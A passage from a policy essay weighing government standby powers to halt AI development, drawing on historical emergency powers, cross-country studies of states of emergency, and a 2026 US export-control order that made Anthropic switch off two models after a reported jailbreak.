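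Officials can use exercises to test part of their power to stop AI work without stopping anyone's work against their will. They can practise on a cluster that the government owns or rents, let test licences expire on a few chips, and prepare orders that they never serve. These exercises would reveal many technical faults, but not whether a large company would obey a real order or how quickly a court would suspend it.

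## How standby powers in other fields were used

Exercises can show that a standby power works, but not whether a government would use it only when it should. Governments have held comparable powers in other fields for decades, and their record offers some evidence on that question. They used four of the seven powers described here: American wage and price controls, the US oil reserve, a clause that restored United Nations sanctions on Iran, and the US president's economic emergency powers. They left three unused: the American military draft, Britain's general emergency powers, and an American power to wind up large financial firms. The important questions in each case are how soon anyone used the power, whether the use matched its stated purpose, and whether the use ended.

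### Wage and price controls

In August 1970, Congress gave President Richard Nixon the power to freeze prices, rents, wages and salaries, although he did not want it. In *Statement on Signing Bill Extending the Defense Production Act*, Nixon (1970) said he signed the bill only because it also renewed defence powers that would otherwise lapse. He recalled that he had not intended to use the controls, and quoted a warning from his predecessor's economic advisers that only an extreme emergency such as all-out war could justify them. He added that if Congress believed the country needed controls, it should make them mandatory. The House had rejected a mandatory freeze by 270 votes to 11, so its members apparently preferred to leave the decision to the president.

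On 15 August 1971, exactly a year after the Economic Stabilization Act became law, President Nixon froze prices and wages. *Executive Order 11615*, published by the American Presidency Project, barred anyone from charging or paying more than the highest rate of the previous 30 days. The freeze lasted 90 days and exempted raw farm products, and each wilful violation carried a fine of up to $5,000. It matched the Act's purpose, although Nixon also wanted to protect the dollar and improve the country's trading position. He did not have to show that an emergency existed. Time reported that the Act let him issue "such orders as he may deem appropriate" to stabilise prices and wages.

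The government had no permanent price inspectors. According to Financial History (2021), officials borrowed 360 tax offices and 2,019 offices of a farm agency to handle questions and requests for exemptions. Surveys showed strong public support for the controls. A meat cutters' union went to court in September, arguing that Congress could not give the president such a power, but the controls continued.

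The controls lasted over 32 months, much longer than the original 90-day freeze. Nixon replaced the freeze with a series of looser controls and asked Congress to extend the Act until 30 April 1974, when it expired. In *Statement About the Termination of the Economic Stabilization Program*, Nixon (1974) conceded that the controls had increasingly become obstacles to the economy. Although he had not wanted the power in the first place, he regretted that Congress had not let him keep it for medical care and construction. The power lapsed only because Congress had given it an expiry date and did not renew it again.

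### The oil reserve

Congress authorised the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975, after foreign oil embargoes, to reduce the harm from supply interruptions. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026) describes three ways to take oil out of it. The president can release oil if an interruption meets conditions set by law. The Secretary of Energy can hold test sales or lend oil to companies, which later return more than they borrowed. Congress can order sales to raise money.

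No president ordered an emergency sale from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve until January 1991, 15 years after the reserve was created. The Department of Energy's *History of SPR Releases* records that officials published the sale notice within 12 hours of the president's authorisation and delivered the first oil 20 days after it. They had rehearsed with a test sale the previous autumn, during Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. Since then, presidents have released oil more often and in larger amounts.

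| Year | Reason for the emergency release | Barrels |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | 17.3 million |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 11.0 million |
| 2011 | Fighting in Libya | 30.6 million |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 180.0 million |
| 2026 | War in Iran | 172 million planned |

The 2022 release from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve was three times as large as the previous three combined. The 2026 release began slowly, with 17.5 million barrels released by 24 April (U.S. Energy Information Administration, *DOE has released 17.5 million barrels from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, 2026). By early August, with the release still under way, the reserve held 298.7 million barrels, its lowest level since January 1983 (Washington Examiner, *Strategic Petroleum Reserve hits lowest level since January 1983*, 2026). That was about 116 million fewer than in mid-March (Fox Business, *Oil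 in US Strategic Petroleum Reserve falls to lowest level since*, 2026).

These releases broadly served the reserve's purpose, but that purpose has widened. Its planners in the 1970s mainly feared physical shortages. The United States has been a net exporter of petroleum since 2020, and GAO now counts softening price shocks as part of the reserve's mission. Almost any foreign crisis can raise the price of oil, so a president has more occasions to open the reserve than its planners expected.

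Congress departed further from the reserve's original purpose. Of the more than 500 million barrels that left the reserve between 1985 and 2025, only a little more than half were released for emergencies. Test sales used about 10 million, and much of the rest was sold to pay for federal spending. *A Legislative ATM*, published by the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, puts the budget value of the sales at about $18.3 billion through 2025 and cites an official estimate that refilling the reserve would cost about $20 billion. The president had to make formal findings before an emergency release, but Congress could sell the oil for other purposes by passing a law.

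A president who releases oil from the reserve has less for the next crisis, which is a reason to hold back. The power to stop training runs has no such limit, because a government can issue a second order as easily as the first.

### Sanctions on Iran

In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The states that negotiated the deal wanted a way to restore UN sanctions if Iran broke its promises. Ordinarily, the UN Security Council can impose sanctions only if at least nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) vetoes them. Russia or China could have used a veto to protect Iran.

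The "snapback" clause in Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, gets around this by reversing what happens if the Council cannot agree:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council that it believes Iran is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that continues the relief from sanctions.
3. If it does not, the old sanctions return automatically.

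Russia and China could not use a veto to stop the sanctions on Iran from returning. They needed the Security Council to pass a resolution continuing sanctions relief, and any of the Western permanent members could veto it. A single participating state with a veto could therefore bring the sanctions back, and the clause required no independent finding that Iran had broken the deal. Britain's representative confirmed that only a notification was needed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

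The only attempt to use the clause in its first ten years failed. The United States tried to trigger it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most of the Council held that a state outside the deal had no right to do so, and the sanctions did not return. France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in, made a valid notification on 28 August 2025. They offered to extend the deadline for using the clause if Iran cooperated with nuclear inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations.

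In September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief, and then on a six-month extension proposed by China and Russia. Each received four votes for, nine against and two abstentions, so neither would have passed even without a veto. AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025) quotes the UN's confirmation that six earlier resolutions applied again from 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, 30 days after the notification.

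This use closely fitted the clause's purpose. France cited inspectors' reports that Iran had exceeded all the deal's limits. China replied that the American withdrawal had left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). These objections matter because even an automatic restriction depends on states willing to enforce it.

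The restored sanctions have no end date. One state could trigger their return, but lifting them requires a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. Restoring them also put monitoring at risk, because Iran responded by moving to suspend its recent agreement with the nuclear inspectors, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A state facing a halt on AI training might likewise expel the inspectors who could confirm its compliance.

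Timing may have mattered as much as Iran's conduct. Resolution 2231 and its snapback clause were due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the three European governments acted seven weeks before that. The approaching expiry date gave them a reason to use their power while they still could, whereas the American price controls ended because the law behind them expired.

### Economic emergencies and the 2025 tariffs

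Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977 to restrain emergency powers. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, trace it to a 1917 law on trade with wartime enemies, which Congress extended to peacetime emergencies in the 1930s. In the 1970s, congressional investigators found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. Congress responded first with a law requiring presidents to review each emergency annually, and then with IEEPA. To use IEEPA, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block or regulate many kinds of transaction in which foreigners have an interest.

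The president first used IEEPA two years later, when Iran took American embassy staff hostage, and that emergency is still open. By 1 September 2025, presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA, and 46 were continuing, according to an updated count by Casey and colleagues. The pace has increased from about 1.5 a year over the first 46 years (69 emergencies) to nearly five a year over the following 20 months (eight emergencies).

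Most of these emergencies were used to impose sanctions, as Congress intended, but the targets shifted from foreign states to terrorists, computer hackers and people connected with the International Criminal Court. Ending an emergency also became harder. Congress could originally do so by a vote of both chambers, but after the Supreme Court ruled that method unconstitutional, Congress had to pass a law, which the president can veto. Congress did not try to end any IEEPA emergency until 2023.

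Donald Trump was the first president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. On 1 February 2025, he announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China over illegal drugs, and on 2 April he added tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from nearly every country over trade deficits. The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) describes how quickly he changed them. In about a week, he raised the trade-deficit rate on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 and then 125 per cent, bringing the total on most of them to 145 per cent.

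Several businesses and states sued. The lower courts found the tariffs unlawful but suspended their own rulings during the appeals, so importers kept paying, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. On 20 February 2026, more than a year after the first announcement, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The Court did not say whether importers would get their money back.

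A year's delay would matter even more for AI. If a court ruled that an order to stop a training run was unlawful, the developer could already have lost its lead, staff or investors. A refund could compensate an importer much more fully than damages could compensate that developer.

The ruling did not end the president's tariffs either. He withdrew most of those based on IEEPA and proclaimed new ones under a 1974 trade law, which no earlier president had used for tariffs and which caps them at 15 per cent and 150 days. Chief Justice Roberts quoted a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", though only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The number of open IEEPA emergencies is consistent with the warning, but some were responses to real threats, and a count cannot distinguish those from emergencies declared because the power was available. Statistical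 studies of emergency powers offer a better test.

### Three powers that stayed unused

The United States keeps a list of people it could conscript. President Carter restored compulsory registration in 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and nearly all men aged 18 to 25 have had to register since. But the president's authority to draft anyone expired in 1973, and Congress would have to pass a new law to restore it. Congress has not done so, even during the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when the armed forces relied on volunteers, called up reservists and kept some soldiers beyond the end of their contracts.

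Military draft registration is the closest parallel to a chip register that runs for years while the restriction is not in force. It shows that a government can maintain a register for decades without using it to conscript anyone. But most AI proposals also include a legal power that officials could activate at once, and the draft system has no such power.

In Britain, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations within hours, with almost the force of an Act of Parliament. They can do so only if the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government used Part 2 before or during the Covid-19 pandemic, even though it seemed designed for that kind of emergency.

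Ministers instead introduced a new bill on 19 March 2020, and the Coronavirus Act became law six days later. They could move so fast because officials had drafted an emergency bill after Exercise Cygnus. The government imposed England's first lockdown under a separate law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. That Act gave Parliament 28 days to approve the regulations, instead of the seven under Part 2, and the regulations could last six months. Ministers argued that they had enough warning to legislate and so did not need Part 2. Critics suspected that ministers preferred powers with less parliamentary control. In either case, the government imposed one of the most severe restrictions in the country's peacetime history without using the standby power.

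The third case is also weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Orderly Liquidation Authority, which lets the government take over and wind up a large financial company if an ordinary bankruptcy would endanger the financial system. Officials did not use it when three sizeable American banks, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, failed between March and May 2023. But the authority excludes banks with insured deposits, and all three had them. It could have applied only to a parent company, such as Silicon Valley Bank's, which went into ordinary bankruptcy.

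The regulators closed the banks with a much older power that they had used hundreds of times. For the first two, they also invoked an exception that let them protect all deposits, including those above the insurance limit. That exception requires two-thirds majorities on the boards of the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer, plus the agreement of the Treasury Secretary, who must first consult the president. The Orderly Liquidation Authority has much the same activation rule for a large banking group. Officials obtained the approvals for the exception within two days of the first failure, so strict voting rules did not prevent them from acting when they wanted to.

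### What separates the used powers from the unused ones

Political risk explains much of the difference. An oil release is expected to lower petrol prices within weeks, and most of the cost comes later, when the government has to refill the reserve. The price freeze was popular. Sanctions mainly hurt foreigners, and the government expected its tariffs to reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion. Conscription, by contrast, would send voters or their children to war. Political risk can change quickly, though. In 1970 Nixon thought price controls were unsuitable for the economy, but within a year he saw an advantage in them.

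A halt to AI training could fall on either side of this line. It would cost a few rich companies a great deal but leave existing services running, so many voters might barely notice. But those companies can lobby, and a government may fear losing ground to other countries. A president might therefore be reluctant to order a halt if the companies are allies, but tempted to if they are opponents.

Standby powers also seem more likely to be used when one person or state can activate them, though the evidence is mixed. One person could order price controls, an emergency oil release or sanctions under IEEPA, and one state with a veto could restore the UN's sanctions, whereas the military draft requires an Act of Congress. But British ministers could have activated Part 2 on their own authority and chose not to, and American bank regulators needed several votes and obtained them over a weekend.

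A specific purpose seems to limit what officials can use a power for, but not how often they use it. Snapback could only restore a fixed list of sanctions on one country, and the Europeans used it for that. Presidents have applied IEEPA's phrase "unusual and extraordinary threat" to hostage-taking, computer crime and trade deficits. A narrow purpose does not bind legislators, however, because they can change the law. The conditions for opening the oil reserve constrained presidents, but Congress sold the oil to fund other programmes.

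The most consistent difference between the cases of use and non-use is whether officials had a substitute. They had one in all three cases of non-use, and it was usually familiar or subject to fewer conditions. Leaders in both countries preferred the tool that constrained them least. When Trump imposed tariffs in 2025, he had several tariff laws to choose from, but they came with caps, time limits or lengthy investigations. He chose IEEPA, which on his reading had none of these, and turned to a capped power only after the Court ruled against him.

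A standby power for AI would also have substitutes. The US government has already used export controls to block two Anthropic models temporarily. If a legislature put strict conditions on a new halt power, ministers might therefore leave it unused and restrict AI under older, looser laws. Counting uses of the new power would then understate how often the government intervened.

### What seven cases cannot show

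Four of the seven powers were used, but that 57 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often standby powers are used. Even if the seven had been picked at random, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 18 and 90 per cent. The selection was also far from random. IEEPA is the most frequently used of the 117 American emergency statutes that Casey and colleagues counted in 2024, and people remember the price freeze and the tariffs because they were so controversial. Few historians study powers that went unused, or that officials used once and then put away, so famous misuses are over-represented.

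The cases also do not measure needless use (*q* in the earlier example). Measuring it would require knowing whether the danger was present at each activation. Inflation was real in 1971, and so were the disruptions to oil supplies and Iran's enrichment of uranium, but people still disagree about whether the responses were justified. The ruling on tariffs does not settle this, because the Court decided what the law allowed, not whether the emergency existed. Neither the draft, which advocates of standby capacity can cite, nor IEEPA, which critics can cite, shows how a government would handle a power over AI.

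| Power | Who can activate it | First use | For its stated purpose? | Did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wage and price controls (1970) | President | After 1 year | Yes, and also to support the dollar | Yes, after 32 months, when the law expired |
| US oil reserve (1975) | President; Congress for other sales | First emergency sale after 15 years | More than half of the oil | Yes, until 2025; the 2026 release was continuing in August |
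| UN snapback on Iran (2015) | Any state still in the deal | After 10 years | Yes, though Russia, China and Iran disputed it | No end date |
| IEEPA (1977) | President | After 2 years | Mostly; the tariffs exceeded the law | 31 of 77 emergencies had ended by September 2025 |
| US draft (registration since 1980) | Congress, by a new law | None; volunteers and reservists instead | – | – |
| UK emergency regulations (2004) | Ministers, with approval in 7 days | None; other laws instead | – | – |
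| US power to wind up large financial firms (2010) | Treasury Secretary, after votes by two agencies | None in 2023; ordinary bank closure instead | – | – |

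## Whether ready capacity makes restriction more likely

Critics of standby capacity fear that a government able to restrict AI will do so more often than it should. Single historical cases cannot test this, because they do not show what the same government would have done without the power. Studies of many countries come closer to testing it. There is also now a direct example from AI, a US government order in June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models.

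### When a government decides to act

Suppose a government restricts AI whenever the harm it expects to avert exceeds the cost of acting. If *p* is the probability it gives to the danger, *H* the harm a restriction averts when the danger is real, and *C* the cost, it acts when

*p* > *C* / *H*

In the earlier example, a prepared restriction averts 600 and costs 100, so the government acts once it puts the probability of danger above 17 per cent. Better equipment might cut the cost to 30, for instance by letting officials stop training runs without switching off whole data centres. The government would then act above 5 per cent.

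| Situation | Harm averted | Cost of acting | Government acts when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capacity | 100 | 100 | 100 per cent (never worthwhile) |
| Capacity | 600 | 100 | 17 per cent |
| Capacity that makes restriction cheaper | 600 | 30 | 5 per cent |

Much of this fall is what the capacity is meant to achieve. A government that acts at exactly 5 per cent, with accurate estimates, will restrict AI needlessly 19 times for each time the danger is real. It still breaks even, because the 20 restrictions cost 600 in total and the one that was needed averts a loss of 600. More frequent needless restriction therefore does not by itself show that the capacity does harm.

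Standby capacity does harm if it makes a restriction easier to order without reducing the losses the restriction causes. Suppose a restriction causes society losses of 100 and would prevent losses of 600 if the danger is real. A minister who once needed a new law and months of preparation now needs only a signature, and so treats the losses from restricting as 30. The minister will act once the probability of danger passes 5 per cent, although society gains on average only above 17 per cent. At 10 per cent, for example, the restriction prevents average losses of 60 but causes losses of 100. A legal power that only makes a restriction quicker to order may create this gap, but equipment that makes the restriction less damaging does not.

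A standby enforcement agency has a reason to overstate the danger it watches for, because its staff and budget depend on that danger. If the true probability of harm is 4 per cent and the agency reports 8 per cent, a government that restricts AI when the probability exceeds 5 per cent will do so by mistake.

Ministers may also feel pressure to use a power because they have it. After a disaster, a minister who left a power unused cannot offer the excuse that they had no power to prevent it. If fear of blame makes averting the harm worth 900 to the minister instead of 600, the threshold for restricting falls from 17 to 11 per cent. Fear of blame for a needless restriction raises the threshold, and the arithmetic does not show which fear is stronger.

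### How emergency powers affect their use

In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) examined states of emergency between 1985 and 2014, when at least 137 countries had one or more. They scored each constitution on how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so. Their later paper, *This time is different?* (2021), explains that the first score depends on who can declare an emergency, who must approve it and how many grounds the constitution accepts. The second depends on whether the government may then dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the media.

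The 2018 study partly supports each side. Where declaring an emergency was easier, governments did so more often after natural disasters, which supports the critics, but no more often after political turmoil. Leaving emergency powers out of the constitution evidently did not prevent declarations, since countries without such provisions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them, usually under ordinary statutes.

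An AI emergency could resemble either a natural disaster or civil unrest. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals would leave visible damage, as an earthquake does. A warning that a training run might produce a dangerous model would be much easier to dispute, and politics might influence a government's judgment of it as much as its judgment of unrest.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) used Covid-19 to compare governments that faced the same threat at about the same time. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency over the pandemic. The paper uses data from 158 countries to estimate the chance that a government would declare one on a given day. How much extra power the government would gain made a large difference to that chance, in democracies as well as autocracies, while how easily it could declare an emergency had no significant effect.

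The paper's own results show that governments were significantly more likely to declare an emergency when more people were infected. This contradicts its conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was "irrelevant". Governments seem to have responded to both the danger and the prospect of more power.

For AI, this suggests that what a standby power allows may matter more than the speed of the procedure. A minister could do little else with a power that only stops training above a fixed amount of compute. A power to take control of any AI company's models could serve many more purposes, so a minister would have more reasons to declare an emergency.

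Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that governments able to rule by decree often did so instead of declaring an emergency. India, for example, imposed a nationwide lockdown by decree alone. The paper reports how likely a democracy was to declare an emergency, given its emergency powers and decree powers.

| What an emergency adds | Weak decree powers | Strong decree powers |
|---|---|---|
| Few extra powers | 79 per cent | 41 per cent |
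| Many extra powers | 79 per cent | 60 per cent |

The left-hand column complicates the main finding. Among democracies with weak decree powers, those that stood to gain many powers were no more likely to declare an emergency than those that stood to gain few. Among autocracies with strong decree powers, those with more to gain declared less often (20 per cent against 45 per cent). The pattern is clearer in the statistical model, which also accounts for infections and several differences between countries.

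Real danger and public opinion matter too. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) studied 79 countries in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* and found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency after more terrorist attacks, but less likely in election years. They suppose that governments expect emergencies to be unpopular. A halt to AI training that left existing services running might not be unpopular, so elections could do less to deter it.

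None of this research measures how often governments act needlessly. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) gives the nearest figure, classing 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13 per cent, as unlawful. This doesn't measure need, because a lawful declaration can be needless and an unlawful one can respond to a real danger. The study also found more unlawful declarations where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, possibly because each additional condition is one more that a government can ignore.

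The countries in these studies also differ in ways the studies may not account for. For example, a country that expects frequent disasters may write an easier emergency procedure into its constitution, and the disasters would then explain both the procedure and the emergencies. A state of emergency also affects a whole population, whereas a halt to AI training would directly affect a few companies. The studies give reason to expect that the design of a power affects its use, but they can't be used to estimate how often a power to restrict AI would be used.

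### Whether powers outlast the crisis

A justified restriction can become needless if it outlasts the danger. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew like a ratchet. It took on new powers in each great crisis, including the two world wars and the Depression, and gave up only some of them afterwards, so it entered the next crisis larger than before. Higgs also thought that people who had seen the government control part of the economy came to accept it.

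Statistical work on lasting effects is consistent with part of this argument. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), a study of 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022) examined natural disasters and found that basic human rights suffered more where governments could declare emergencies more easily. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, since a democracy already in trouble is more likely to have an emergency.

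Nixon's wage and price controls only partly fit Higgs's account. The general controls ended in 1974, but federal price controls on oil continued until 1981. With AI, the habit of intervening may outlast the formal order. A government could lift a halt after a month and still expect developers to ask permission before each large training run.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who used it to defend their own systems. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

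According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

At 1 p.m. on 12 June, the government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The source says the caller gave no details of the threat. An administration official told Axios that the two sides had already been talking for hours and that Anthropic would not withdraw the model.

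At 5.21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

The government argued that a broken safeguard would give the public the abilities of Mythos. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. Another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness"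 about the release.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the facts, saying it had heard only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the technique had revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model immune to every jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models.

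Anthropic later tested its claim, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders normally ask.

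Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged its first changes inadequate, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On 26 June, the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests.

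On the public evidence, the order looks broader than the danger required. The official told Axios that the government had run its own tests but gave no results, so outsiders cannot rule out that the government knew of a greater danger.

### Whether the law allowed it

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send such a letter immediately, without seeking public comment. It had often used these letters to stop chip sales to China, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

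Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

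A harder question was whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but the weights stay on the company's servers. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

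Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible government defence that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign company can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own on the answers. According to the essay, this defence would probably fail because the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run as an export, even though people can reconstruct the source code from it.

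Other lawyers were more favourable to the government. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible but thought a ban on all foreign access would be hard to justify if Anthropic's filters worked. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the view that officials used a very broad authority as intended, by stopping the possible export first and leaving the technical arguments for later. A company that used Fable and employed people in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

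### A stretched power or a missing one

Opponents of standby capacity can cite the June order as proof that governments stretch whatever powers they have. The Commerce Department applied export rules to a service it had previously said was not an export, a day after one company's chief executive mentioned a problem with another company's product. The government lost very little by issuing the letter, while Anthropic says the product it withdrew had reached hundreds of millions of people. A low threshold for restriction is harmful when, as in this case, a minister loses much less from the restriction than society does.

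Some evidence also suggests that officials had motives besides the danger. The Defense Department had already named Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. An administration official said of the company, "They screwed us" (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been urging emergency export controls before Fable came out. The NSA may have been eager to act, but it also knows more than most about cyberattacks and may have been right to worry.

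An advocate of standby capacity can draw the opposite lesson, that a government without a suitable tool will use a crude one. Officials were worried about one jailbreak, but the rules they used required sorting people by nationality, which Anthropic could not do. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that without broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue private orders to single companies. A law written for this purpose could have let officials order a fix within days, or suspend only a model's cybersecurity functions.

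A formal review might also have raised the problem earlier. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times of the planned release, and that the government had not objected. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted fixed rules for reviewing new models instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Rozenshtein likewise thinks Congress should create a framework with clear standards.

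The Commerce Secretary's reported reply to Amodei counts against the advocates. After reading the letter, Amodei realised that Anthropic would have to take the models offline and called the Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the total shutdown was intended, not an accident of using export law, and a more precise tool would have prevented it only if the law had also forbidden the broader response.

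The next case does not clearly support either side. On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. This milder measure suggests that officials can be more precise when they have time. But they did not have to issue an order, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to a company that refused. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," one person told Axios after the first case. Once a government has shown that it will use a power, the threat may be enough to make companies comply, and nobody will record those interventions as uses of the power.

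The two interpretations are compatible. The government stretched an old power partly because it had no better one, and it might stretch a new one too. A purpose-built power would reduce needless restrictions only if it replaced the old powers, and the June order shows how easily officials can choose between laws. The kind of capacity also matters, because most proposals concern training and this dispute was about a finished model. A chip register would not have helped, but technical staff whose judgement officials trusted might have.

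### Developers who rely on a brake

Standby capacity could also make the danger itself more likely through moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they expect someone else to limit the damage. AI developers might push ahead with a risky training run because they expect the government to stop them if necessary, and legislators might neglect other safety measures because they think the government could halt development.

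The earlier example shows how much complacency among developers would cancel the benefit of standby capacity. With a 10 per cent chance of danger, an unprepared society has an expected loss of 100. If the danger is real, a prepared society loses 500, of which the restriction fails to avert 400 and causes 100. Including the 5 for building the capacity, its expected loss is 55. If developers took enough extra risk to raise the probability of danger to 19 per cent, that expected loss would rise to 100, the same as without the capacity, even if the government never restricted AI needlessly.

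If the brake is less reliable, a smaller increase cancels its benefit. If the government recognises the danger and acts in time in only half of cases, an increase from 10 to about 13 per cent is enough. The worst case is therefore a brake that developers trust but that often fails.

There is little direct evidence that people take greater risks because tools for slowing AI development might one day exist. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build such tools. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A critic could say that the signatories wanted permission to continue. Experts quoted by Nolan instead explain that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. The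 statement does not show that the prospect of these tools led anyone to take a greater risk.

The June order seems to have made developers more careful, at least for a while. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and said it would monitor reports of serious jailbreaks around the clock. It had strong reasons to avoid another shutdown because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

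But that restriction fell on one company while its rivals stayed open. A halt of every developer at once would leave their competitive positions much as before, so each would have less reason to be careful. If developers expected such a halt, they might even hurry to finish their largest training runs before it began.

Fear of restrictions may also make companies share fewer safety findings. Herrera and Nolan report that some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic. A company that has seen a safety report lead to the shutdown of a partner's product may hesitate to send another, which would make the danger harder to recognise in time.

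### How likely needless use is

No study measures *q*, the probability that a government restricts AI when the danger is absent. The evidence makes it hard to argue that *q* is close to zero when one official can impose a restriction by sending a letter. The United States used such a power against a frontier model within four days of its release, on grounds that several security experts considered weak. However, one case cannot establish a rate, and the government was already in conflict with the company.

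A small yearly risk of needless restriction adds up over time. A 2 per cent chance each year would become 18 per cent over ten years, and a 5 per cent chance would become 40 per cent. Someone who judges a proposal by how the present government would behave considers only the first few years of that risk.

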